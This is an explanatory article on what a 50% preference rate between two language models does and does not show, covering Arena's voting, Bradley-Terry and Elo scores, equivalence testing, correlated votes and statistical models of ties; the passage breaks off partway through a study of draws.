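# What a 50% head-to-head preference rate does and does not reveal about two language models

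## How two models are compared and how a 50% result arises

A head-to-head preference rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one language model's answers to another's. (Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) In each of many comparisons, both models answer the same prompt and a rater picks the better answer. Developers and buyers rely on these rates because much of what people ask a chatbot for has no single correct answer. Most people shown two cover letters, for example, can say which one they would send, even though neither letter is right or wrong. The raters are usually human, but evaluators sometimes use another language model, called an LLM judge, to save money.

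A 50% preference rate is harder to interpret than an 80% rate, because it can result from two equal models or from several situations in which the models differ a lot. Someone choosing between the models would want to know which is the case, but can't tell from the percentage alone.

### One comparison from start to finish

The best-known source of such rates is Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users across 150 countries.

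A user types a prompt on any subject. Arena picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the two answers side by side, without names. The user then votes for one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two other buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for users who can't decide; users can also keep chatting with the same pair until one model seems better. Arena reveals the names only after the vote. It then draws a new pair for the next message, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible don't affect the ranking. Arena also searches conversations for words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic" and drops those in which a model has revealed its identity.

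Raters choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that a large crowd will never share one grading scale, but each person in it can still compare two answers.

On Arena, the person who wrote the prompt casts the vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for a public set of 128,287 Arena prompts, reports that prompts almost never recur from one pair of models to another. Arena therefore hardly ever collects two opinions on the same pair of answers.

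### Many votes, one percentage

Model A's win rate against model B is the average score across votes, where a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B counts as 0. A tie, where the interface allows one, is either excluded or counted as half a win. In the results that Chiang and colleagues published, a few pairs have a win rate of 0.50 to two decimals, including OpenAI's GPT-4-0613 against Mistral Medium, over 566 battles, and Mistral Medium against Anthropic's Claude 2.1, over 382.

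Each of those figures estimates an expected value, which is the average vote over an unlimited number of comparisons between the two models. At least three things change from one comparison to the next, and the expected value averages over all of them.

The win rate between two models depends on the topic of the prompts. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an LLM judge compare GPT-4-0613 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on movie recommendations. Thirty prompts are too few to distinguish 53.3% from 50%, but chance doesn't explain the gap between the two topics.

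Chiang and colleagues expected most of Arena's voters to be hobbyists and researchers. A different group of voters might well also produce a different rate for the same two models.

Finally, a language model generates text partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt can vary in quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) therefore defines a model as a rule that assigns a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In a comparison, the rater sees one response drawn from A's distribution and one from B's.

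Put together, with $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for the rater, $a$ and $b$ for the two answers, and $v_r(x,a,b)$ for the score of the resulting vote:

$$W = \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A(x),\; b\sim B(x)}\big[\,v_r(x,a,b)\,\big]$$

The prompt and the rater share one expectation because on Arena they arrive together: programmers bring programming questions.

A model's overall win rate is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts users submit. Arena (2026) classifies about a third of the text votes it had counted by 22 November (3,086,586 of 9,241,799) as concerning software and IT. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the overall win rate as an integral of prompt-by-prompt win rates, and point out that queries in the database language SQL make up only 0.6% of what users submit. A model could therefore be very bad at SQL with little effect on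 its overall win rate.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. These chats have longer and harder prompts, and more of them involve coding. Win rates from 2025 and late 2026 are therefore averages over somewhat different mixes of prompts.

What averaging discards is everything about the spread. Write $p$ for A's chance of winning with one particular rater on one particular prompt. Then $W$ is the average of $p$. Leaving ties aside, the individual votes scatter around $W$ with variance $W(1-W)$, and that variance has two parts:

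$$W(1-W) = \mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The first part is chance within a given rater and prompt, as when a rater wavers or a model happens to produce one of its weaker drafts. The second is real variation in $p$ across raters or prompts. When $W$ is one half, the left side equals 1/4, but the split between the two parts on the right can vary. If every $p$ is one half, all the variance is chance. The same $W$ also arises when every $p$ is 0 or 1 and half the votes go each way, in which case the rater and prompt fully determine each vote.

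Single votes can't show how the quarter divides. That requires repeated votes from the same rater on the same prompt, or at least a label for grouping the votes. Prompts can be grouped by topic, but raters are harder to group. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that its Arena data carry no voter identities, so the analysis could not separate disagreement between users from noise within one user's votes.

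### From percentages to scores

With 427 models on the leaderboard there are 90,951 possible pairs, or about a hundred votes per pair on average, and none at all where one model left the site before the other arrived. Arena therefore ranks models by a score that pools votes across pairs. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Each competitor gets one number, $u$, and the difference between two numbers fixes the probability of a win:

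$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Equal scores give exactly 50%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the size of the unit. Arena stretches and shifts the scores into the range that chess players know from the Elo rating system, a step that Arena calls "purely cosmetic". On that scale a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

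$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R$ is the score in Elo points, and one unit of $u$ equals about 174 points. A model with a 50-point lead is expected to win $1/(1+10^{-0.125})$, or about 57%, of comparisons, so the trailing model still wins about 43 in 100.

That is a larger gap than any within the current top fifteen. On Arena's leaderboard of 22 November, the first model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has 1,527 points and the fifteenth has 1,493. By the formula, the leader should beat the fifteenth model about 55% of the time. The raw share of votes may differ somewhat because Arena's fit also corrects for the style of the answers. Near-even results are therefore normal among strong models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* also finds win probabilities near 53% in Arena's data. It attributes the narrow spread partly to groups of voters whose preferences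 conflict, mainly along language lines, and doesn't conclude that the models are much alike.

Two models can also have equal scores without ever being compared directly, since each score is based on votes against many opponents. Whether such an indirect tie is as reliable as a direct one depends on the assumptions of the statistical model used to compute the scores. The example below uses only direct votes.

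### Five ways to reach 50%

Suppose people cast 1,000 votes between models A and B, and the win rate is 50%. The five situations below would each produce this result. The counts are expected values; a real tally would usually differ slightly.

1. The toss-up. The models are equally good. With every rater and on every prompt A has a 50% chance of winning, and the votes fall 500 to 500.
2. The split by task. Half the prompts ask for code and half for prose. A has an 80% chance on each coding prompt and a 20% chance on each writing prompt, so it wins 400 of the first 500 and 100 of the other 500.
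3. The split by taste. Half the raters always prefer A's manner (brief and blunt, say) and half always prefer B's (long and friendly). Again 500 votes each.
4. Mostly ties. Raters declare 900 ties, and each model wins 50 times. The rate is 50% whether one drops the ties (50 of 100) or counts each as half a win (500 of 1,000).
5. Random clicking. Raters who read both answers with care would prefer A 70% of the time. These raters don't read. They click left or right as the mood takes them, and A gets 500 votes.

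Four of the five cases produce a tally of 500 to 500. The mostly-ties case produces a different tally, but only if the interface has a tie button and the published result includes the ties.

Knowing the spread of $p$ would help tell some of these cases apart. In the toss-up, all of the variance of 1/4 comes from chance. In the split by task, 0.16 comes from chance and 0.09 from variation between prompts. In the split by taste, all of it comes from variation between raters. But random clicking looks the same as the toss-up on this measure, because a rater who clicks at random has a 50% chance of choosing A every time. Distinguishing those two cases requires some check on the raters.

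The reason to bother is that the sensible response differs from case to case.

When two models are preferred about equally often, it makes sense to choose the cheaper one, and the savings can be large. Arena lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (High) at 1,503 points and a median cost of $0.07 per task, and its Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) at 1,502 points and $0.24. The one-point lead gives Opus a predicted win rate of 50.1%. A buyer who takes that at face value would pay less than a third as much for answers that people like equally well.

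The same reasoning goes wrong in the split by task. A buyer who picks B because it is cheaper gets a model that loses four times in five on coding prompts. The buyer would do better to use A for code and B for prose. This is realistic, because *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that model rankings in Arena's data differ substantially between categories of prompt, and Frick and colleagues built a router, a program that predicts which of 34 models will do best on a given prompt and sends the prompt to that model. In a trial on Arena in January 2025, their best router scored 1,389 points, against 1,364 for the strongest single model available to it. A 25-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, so the gain was real but much smaller than the 80% in the invented example, where the two models' strengths are exactly opposite.

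Routing prompts by topic doesn't help when the split comes from taste, because the raters disagree about the same answers to the same prompts. If a company picks one model for everyone, half its users would prefer the other. It should let users choose, or learn each user's preference and act on it. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to single-score rankings, arguing that when users want different behaviour, one number per model can systematically misrepresent some of them.

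If most comparisons are ties, the cheaper model is again the natural choice, and the buyer has direct evidence that few people will notice the switch. Reading some of the 900 ties first would still be worthwhile. If the models tied because both answers were bad, the buyer should probably look for a third model.

If raters click at random, the buyer needs a better test, with other raters, clearer instructions or some way to catch people who aren't reading. In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, because it considers such votes arbitrary and unrelated to the quality of the answers. The filter can only work on users who vote often enough to show a pattern. A buyer who relies on the 50% result without running a better test, and chooses B because it is cheaper, gives up a model that careful readers would prefer seven times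 in ten.

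## How many votes it takes to call two models equal

When 100 votes split 50 to 50, a company can truthfully say that its test found no difference between the two models, but 100 votes are too few to rule out a large one. If raters in general prefer model A 55% of the time, a standard significance test on 100 votes will miss that preference more than four times in five.

In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say that confusing "no significant difference" with "no difference" is one of the most common misreadings in the scientific literature. They point out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference large enough to matter or that the sample was too small or too variable to detect one.

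### The margin of error around 50%

The usual way to express the precision of a win rate is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate if one repeated the test many times. For an observed win rate $\hat W$ from $n$ independent decisive votes, it is approximately

$$\hat W \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat W(1-\hat W)}{n}}$$

At an even result the second term is $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the margin of error therefore takes four times as many votes.

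| Votes, split evenly | 95% interval for the win rate | Same interval in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 69 either way |
| 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 22 either way |
| 10,000 | 49.0% to 51.0% | 7 either way |

The middle row is less precise than it may look, because an even split of 1,000 votes is compatible with either model leading by about two thirds of the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's leaderboard. GPT-4-0613 and Mistral Medium had an even result over 566 battles. The interval for that result would run from about 46% to 54% even if every vote had picked a winner.

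Very small leads are impractical to measure with direct votes. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) leads Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) by one Elo point, which corresponds to a win rate 0.14 percentage points above 50%. Measuring that lead to within one Elo point either way would take about 460,000 decisive votes between the two models.

The interval also covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which votes were collected. It can't distinguish careful votes from random ones, because ten thousand random clicks would also give about 50% with a margin of one percentage point.

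### Testing for equivalence

If "no significant difference" is taken as proof of equality, a smaller test is more likely to conclude that two things are equal. Castura (2018), in *Equivalence Tests and Non-inferiority Tests for Sensory Applications*, demonstrates this with simulated triangle tests, in which a taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Two products counted as similar if fewer than 30% of people could tell them apart. The true figure was 10%, so the correct conclusion was "similar". The procedure reached that conclusion in 71% of runs with 66 tasters but in only 2.5% with 660, because the larger test nearly always detected the small difference.

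Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester starts by assuming that the models differ by an amount that matters, and needs evidence to give up that assumption. The most common version consists of two one-sided tests. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits it to Schuirmann and Westlake, and describes its wide use in checking that two formulations of a drug have equivalent effects. For two language models it works like this:

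1. Before collecting votes, choose an equivalence margin. With a margin of 2 points, any true win rate between 48% and 52% counts as equal.
2. Test the hypothesis that A's true win rate is 48% or lower. Reject it if the observed rate is more than 1.645 standard errors above 48%. (The standard error here is the square-root term in the formula above.)
3. Test the hypothesis that A's true win rate is 52% or higher, and reject it if the observed rate is more than 1.645 standard errors below 52%.
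4. Declare the models equivalent only if both rejections succeed.

This amounts to drawing a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test has a 5% risk of error. The true rate can't be below 48% and above 52% at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5%.

The method requires many votes. In Castura's example, consumers pick the saltier of two products, and the margin is 8 points. An even split among 100 consumers would just fail, because the 90% interval extends 8.2 points either way. With a margin of 2 points, 1,000 votes can't establish equivalence, because even a 500–500 tie gives an interval from 47.4% to 52.6%. Even with an exact tie, it would take about 1,690 votes.

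Two models can also differ measurably and still count as equivalent. Suppose A wins 5,110 of 10,000 votes. The 95% interval runs from 50.1% to 52.1%, which excludes 50%, so A is slightly preferred. The 90% interval runs from 50.3% to 51.9%, which is inside the 2-point margin, so the models also count as equivalent. With 50 wins in 100 votes, the same tests would show neither a difference nor equivalence.

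A tester who wants a good chance of success, and not just a possible one, needs many more votes. Write $\delta$ for the margin as a fraction, and suppose the true rate is exactly 50%. For one of the two tests to succeed 90% of the time, the number of decisive votes must be

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2}{4\delta^2}$$

With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives about 5,350 votes, at which each test fails 10% of the time. Equivalence requires both tests to succeed, and they fail on different occasions (one when A's tally is too low, the other when it is too high), so the chance of declaring equivalence is only 80%. To raise it to 90%, each test may fail only 5% of the time, which changes the 1.282 in the formula to 1.645 and raises the requirement to about 6,760 votes.

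| Margin | In Elo points | Votes to show A is not worse by more than the margin | Votes to show equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 35 | 860 | 1,080 |
| 3 points | 21 | 2,380 | 3,010 |
| 2 points | 14 | 5,350 | 6,760 |
| 1 point | 7 | 21,400 | 27,100 |

These are the most favourable figures, because they assume that the models are exactly even. If the true rate is 51%, it is only one point from the nearer edge of a 2-point margin, and a 90% chance of success takes about 21,400 votes. The figures in the table also include only decisive votes. If three votes in ten are ties and the tester drops them, getting 6,760 decisive votes requires collecting about 9,700. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) also found that Bradley-Terry rankings needed many more comparisons to stabilise when a large share of the comparisons were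 ties.

Someone has to choose the margin, because statistics can't determine it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect that anyone would care about, and recommends fixing it in advance. Someone who picks the margin after seeing the votes can always find one wide enough to call the models equal. A buyer who would save two thirds of the cost by switching models might well accept losing 55 comparisons in 100. That 5-point shortfall from an even split may be too large for a hospital choosing a model to explain test results to patients.

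### Parity claims in consumer testing

Companies that sell food and household goods have faced this question for decades, usually because they want to advertise that a product is as good as the market leader or to replace an ingredient without losing customers. Their standards have moved from something close to the "no significant difference" approach towards equivalence testing.

The older approach appears in the *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012) from ASTM, which publishes technical standards. For a parity claim, ASTM advised testers to accept a 20% risk of finding a preference that doesn't exist so that the risk of missing a real one was only 5%. The tester also chose the largest split that would still count as parity. If that split was 55 to 45, a one-sided test required 618 respondents. If the preferred product got fewer votes than a critical number in a table,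 the tester concluded that there was no preference. Fixing the sample size in advance guards against tests that are too small to find anything, but the tester still infers parity from a failure to find a difference, which is the logic Castura criticises.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2024) uses the word "parity" only for hypotheses with both an upper and a lower bound. It lists three possible outcomes of an ordinary two-sided preference test: the product loses, it wins, or the test can't show a difference. ASTM adds that the third outcome doesn't necessarily mean that people like the products about equally, and suggests further testing for a company that wants to claim they do.

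A company that changes its own recipe to save money wouldn't mind if people preferred the new version, so it only needs to check that the new version isn't much less popular. ASTM recommends a non-inferiority test for this case. The test sets only a lower bound, perhaps a 45 to 55 split against the new version, and needs fewer respondents than a parity test. Someone replacing a language model with a cheaper one can likewise use the smaller numbers in the third column of the table above.

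ASTM's *Standard Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (2022) defines an equivalence claim in advertising, such as "tastes as good as brand X", as a claim that two products are similar enough to be equivalent in practice. According to the guide, supporting such a claim may take more respondents than supporting a claim of superiority. Sipos, Galambosi and colleagues (2025), describing the international standard for paired comparisons in *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science*, write that it takes twice as many for the same statistical accuracy. The factor depends on the chosen error rates. With those used in the table, equivalence takes only about a quarter more votes than a one-sided test for a difference of the same size.

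### Votes that share a rater or a prompt

All these numbers hold only if the votes are independent. Suppose 50 people cast 20 votes each. Someone who likes short answers will tend to vote for the terser model all 20 times, so their twentieth vote adds less information than their first. Additional votes also add less information when several raters judge answers to the same prompt, because model A may happen to be strong on that prompt.

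Let each rater cast $m$ votes, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two votes by the same rater. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be for independent votes by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of only 0.1 between votes from the same rater, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$. The 1,000 votes give the same precision as about 345 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error grows from 3.1 to 5.3 percentage points.

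The correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variance, $W(1-W)$, that comes from differences between raters. In the split by taste, that share is 100%, so 1,000 votes from 50 raters give no more information about the win rate than 50 votes, and the margin of error is 14 points.

Collecting more votes from the same people or on the same prompts soon stops making the win rate more precise. With 200 fixed prompts and a within-prompt correlation of 0.2, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 200/0.2, or 1,000, however many raters judge each prompt. New prompts and new raters improve precision more, although repeated votes are useful for studying the raters themselves.

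Published intervals often ignore dependence between votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) says that its uncertainty estimates for leaderboard scores leave out, among other things, dependence between votes on the same prompt. Repeated prompts are rare on Arena, but repeat voters may not be, and nobody can calculate their effect from data without voter identities. Similarly, food laboratories that run short of tasters sometimes ask the same people to taste again, and Sipos and colleagues note that no standard method exists for analysing the results.

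### Ties on Arena's leaderboard

Arena gives each model a unique rank, based only on its score, and beside it a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval;
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end.

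Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. Arena-Rank, the open-source program behind the leaderboard, calculates the confidence intervals behind these spreads. According to the announcement from LMArena, as the company was then called, the program uses a formula, while the older code resampled the votes many times. The announcement's example uses 95% intervals.

In an invented example, model X scores 1,510, Y scores 1,504 and Z scores 1,495, each with an interval of 4 points either way. The intervals of X and Y overlap, so each has a rank spread of 1 to 2, and Arena would call them tied. Z's interval is entirely below both, so its rank spread is 3 to 3.

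That tie means the rule failed to separate X from Y. The rule has no equivalence margin, so it can't show that they are equal, and in this example they probably aren't. Their scores differ by 6 points, and if the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 11.7 points, which excludes zero. Two scores' intervals can overlap even when a direct test would find a difference, because one score is unlikely to be far too high while the other is far too low.

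Adding another model can also create a tie between two existing ones. Suppose a new model is added with few votes and a score of 1,505, give or take 25. The worst possible rank of both X and Y drops to 3, which is also Z's best possible rank. Z is now tied with both by Arena's definition, although its interval overlaps neither of theirs and nobody has cast a new vote on X, Y or Z.

Ties of this kind tend to disappear as votes accumulate. When Arena began counting votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it expected the extra votes to narrow the intervals and stabilise the ranks sooner. Those votes could separate two tied models even if neither model had changed.

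The unique ranks have the opposite weakness, since they impose an order even where none exists. Levtsov and Ustalov had three programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random. All three were right half the time, but a Bradley-Terry ranking consistently favoured one of them. The researchers attribute this to that program having more evaluated pairs.

### How few votes can reverse the order

The order of close models can depend on a handful of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had to remove only two votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes to make two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top of the leaderboard.

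Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between the two leading scores, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check that the order changed. This avoided trying all 1.65 billion pairs of votes, which would have taken too long. Both removed votes were losses by one of the GPT-4 versions to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on the fit because the Bradley-Terry model gave them a low probability.

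Removing a few votes can reverse the order of two models largely because they are nearly tied. In a tally of 500 to 500, removing a single vote puts one model ahead. The same method also reversed the top two teams in a set of 109,892 professional basketball games by removing 17 of them, even though basketball results don't depend on voters' opinions. The finding is a good reason to ignore the order of two models with nearly equal scores, but it is weaker evidence that the votes are bad.

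MT-bench was by far the most robust of the sets of votes on language models. Experts compared six models on 80 carefully written questions, and changing the leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain this robustness. The gap between the top two models' scores probably matters too, since their analysis links fragility to small gaps.

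Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversing votes and adding new ones. In the Arena set, reversing three votes or removing five was enough to change the leader. Both teams used approximate searches, so even fewer changes might be enough. Random changes barely affected the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter test, which required the lower-ranked model to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but only 19 removals for the models ranked 22nd and 23rd in the Arena set. Confidence intervals measure uncertainty from random sampling, so they give little protection against someone who can choose which votes to delete.

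Removing one model can also change how the others rank. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model in the Arena set, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. Every vote between the remaining models was kept, but 28 of those models changed rank, one by ten places.

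## How ties are counted and what they mean

Suppose model A wins 10% of the votes against model B, loses 10% and ties the other 80%. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 50%. It is also 50% if A wins half the votes, loses half and never ties. Readers therefore need the share of ties as well, to tell whether most raters saw no difference worth reporting or every rater picked a side.

That share takes some interpreting too, because raters press the tie button for several reasons and evaluators count the result in several ways.

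### Counting ties

Let $w$, $t$ and $l$ be the shares of votes that A wins, ties and loses. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of $w + t/2$. Dropping the ties gives $w/(w+l)$. A third method splits the ties in proportion to the decisive votes, so a model with 60% of the decisive votes also gets 60% of the ties. This gives the same win rate as dropping the ties, but makes the sample look larger than it is.

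The methods differ only when the record is uneven. If A wins 30% of the votes, ties 50% and loses 20%, its win rate is 55% with half credit and 60% with either of the other methods. In general:

$$W_{\text{half}}-\tfrac12=(1-t)\left(W_{\text{drop}}-\tfrac12\right)$$

Half credit shrinks A's lead by the share of ties. When 80% of votes are ties and A wins 60% of the rest, its half-credit win rate is only 52%. A company deciding whether to switch models might reasonably use the 52%, since most of its users wouldn't notice the change. The 60% is more useful for judging which model is better when people do see a difference.

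The choice also affects the margin of error. For an even record of $n$ independent votes, the standard error of the half-credit rate is $\sqrt{(w+l)/4n}$, which shrinks as ties become more common. If 800 of 1,000 votes are ties and the rest split evenly, the 95% interval is 1.4 points either way with half credit and 6.9 points with ties dropped. With half credit, these votes are enough to establish equivalence within a 2-point margin, but the 200 left after dropping ties are far too few. Anyone who claims that two models are equivalent should therefore say how they counted ties, and preferably choose the method before collecting the votes.

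Consumer researchers had the same problem with people who answered "no preference". Baumgardner and Tatham, two market researchers, describe the three methods above as common practice and recommend a test that keeps all three outcomes:

$$z=\frac{w-l}{\sqrt{(w+l)/(n-1)}}$$

Here $z$ is the lead measured in standard errors, and a value beyond 1.96 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. The table applies each method to 100 votes, of which A wins 30, ties 50 and loses 20.

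| Treatment of the 50 ties | Tally tested | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as a third outcome | 30, 50, 20 | 1.41 |
| Dropped | 30 to 20 | 1.41 |
| Split evenly | 55 to 45 | 1.00 |
| Split in proportion | 60 to 40 | 2.00 |

Only the proportional split produces a significant difference, and it does so by counting 50 people who expressed no preference as if they had expressed one. Baumgardner and Tatham call this method "especially dangerous" for that reason. The even split makes the test less sensitive when it is used with the standard error for votes without ties, which is too large here. With the correct standard error, the even split also gives a $z$ of 1.41.

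*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared three ways of handling ties in Arena votes: dropping them, giving each model half credit, and counting every tie against one of the two models. Neither of the last two methods made small preferences easier to detect than dropping ties did.

### Ties as differences too small to report

The methods described so far dispose of ties before calculating a win rate. Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to predict how often ties occur. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard versions.

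The first, by Rao and Kupper (1967), uses a threshold. A rater perceives the difference between two answers with some error, so the perceived difference is $u_A-u_B$ plus random noise. If it is larger than a threshold $\eta$, the rater votes for A. If it is below $-\eta$, the rater votes for B. Anything in between is a tie. With the same kind of noise as in the Bradley-Terry model, and writing $\pi=e^{u}$ for each model's strength and $\nu=e^{\eta}$ for the tie parameter, the probabilities are

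$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\nu\pi_B},\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_B}{\nu\pi_A+\pi_B}$$

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\pi_A\pi_B}{(\pi_A+\nu\pi_B)(\nu\pi_A+\pi_B)}$$

For two equal models, the tie probability simplifies to $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$. When $\nu=1$, the threshold is zero, so there are no ties. When $\nu=2$, a third of votes are ties, and the 80% tie rate in the opening example requires $\nu=9$. Even with equal models, noise pushes some votes past the threshold, which is one reason people can name a winner between identical items.

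Davidson (1970) started from an assumption about choice: adding a tie option should leave the odds between A and B unchanged. His formulas are

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}},\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}$$

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}$$

The tie probability for equal models is now $\nu/(2+\nu)$, which is one third when $\nu=1$. The two tie parameters are on different scales, so a value of 2 for one doesn't mean the same as a value of 2 for the other.

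Davidson's model and the Rao-Kupper model differ in which votes a tie button replaces. In Davidson's model, ties replace the same fraction of each language model's wins, so the remaining wins and losses still have the odds $\pi_A/\pi_B$. In the Rao-Kupper model, ties replace a larger fraction of the weaker language model's wins, because those wins tend to be narrower. Dropping the ties then makes the stronger language model's lead look too big.

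The same votes can produce an estimated gap twice as large, depending on how ties are counted. If model A has 30% wins, 50% ties and 20% losses, counting each tie as half a win gives A a lead of 35 Elo points. The Rao-Kupper model gives 47 points, and Davidson's model gives 70, the same as dropping the ties.

In both tie models, ties are most common between equally strong language models and become rarer as the gap in strength grows. Each has one tie parameter that applies to every pair. The table shows how quickly the tie probability falls as the gap grows when a third of votes between equally strong models are ties.

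| Gap in Elo points | Ties, Rao-Kupper ($\nu=2$) | Ties, Davidson ($\nu=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 34 | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| 100 | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| 200 | 25.1% | 29.9% |
| 400 | 11.9% | 22.3% |

The tie rate barely changes across a gap of 34 points, the difference between first and fifteenth place on Arena's leaderboard. Even if these statistical models were exactly right, the tie rate would be nearly useless for telling an equal pair of top language models from a slightly unequal one.

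When an LLM judge rates answers, the threshold for a tie may come from the scoring scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had identical scores. The same judge then compared pairs directly, with ties allowed. On 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference ratings showed a preference, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its verdicts matched the reference. Most of the original ties therefore came from coarse scoring, and the judge could usually detect a difference when it compared the answers directly.

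### How well the threshold models fit Arena's votes

Ameli and colleagues tested the standard tie models on 1,374,996 Arena votes involving 129 models and 3,455 pairs. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. In slides for the same work, Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) put the share at over a third. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure includes "both are bad" votes, which are about as common as ties on Arena.

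The slides give a prediction error of 10% to 20% for the standard models on Arena's data. Some pairs tie much more often than their scores would suggest, and others much less. Ameli and colleagues therefore replaced the single threshold with one for each pair, $\eta_{ij}$. Estimating 3,455 thresholds separately would invite overfitting (fitting the accidents of one set of votes), so they built each threshold by adding a contribution from each of the two models:

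$$\eta_{ij}=g_i\cdot\phi_j+g_j\cdot\phi_i$$

Here $g_i$ is a list of numbers estimated from model $i$'s votes, and $\phi_i$ is a list fixed in advance. Longer lists allow more complicated patterns of ties.

Ameli and colleagues' detailed results show that the error in predicted tie counts fell by a factor of between six and seven, not the two orders of magnitude they describe. The root-mean-square error per pair, which gives more weight to pairs with many votes, fell from 103.5 votes with the original Rao-Kupper model to 15.8 with the most elaborate version. Both errors were measured on the votes used to fit the models.

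On votes held back for testing, a medium-sized version reduced the error from 67.4 to about 32. The most elaborate version, which has 3,225 parameters for 3,455 pairs, only reduced it to 67.1. Ameli and colleagues attribute this poor result to overfitting.

Halving the error on new votes is still good evidence that one threshold isn't enough. How often two models tie may depend on things their scores can't capture. Two models with similar scores may rarely tie if one writes terse answers and the other long ones, while two models from the same company may tie often because their answers are alike.

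The order of the models changed much less than the fit did. Ameli and colleagues found that the rankings from all 30 versions they tried were highly correlated, with the top places especially stable. How ties are treated therefore matters more for the size of a gap, and for whether to call it a gap at all, than for which model ranks first.

### Whether ties show that models are close

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question the assumption that a tie is evidence of equal ability and suggest that it usually reflects the prompt. For example, if someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a much weaker one will both answer "Paris" and tie because the question is easy.

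They used three public sets of votes from Arena:

- 106,000 votes on 55 text models;
- 24,000 votes on 13 models that search the web;
- 30,000 votes on 17 models that can interpret images.

Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

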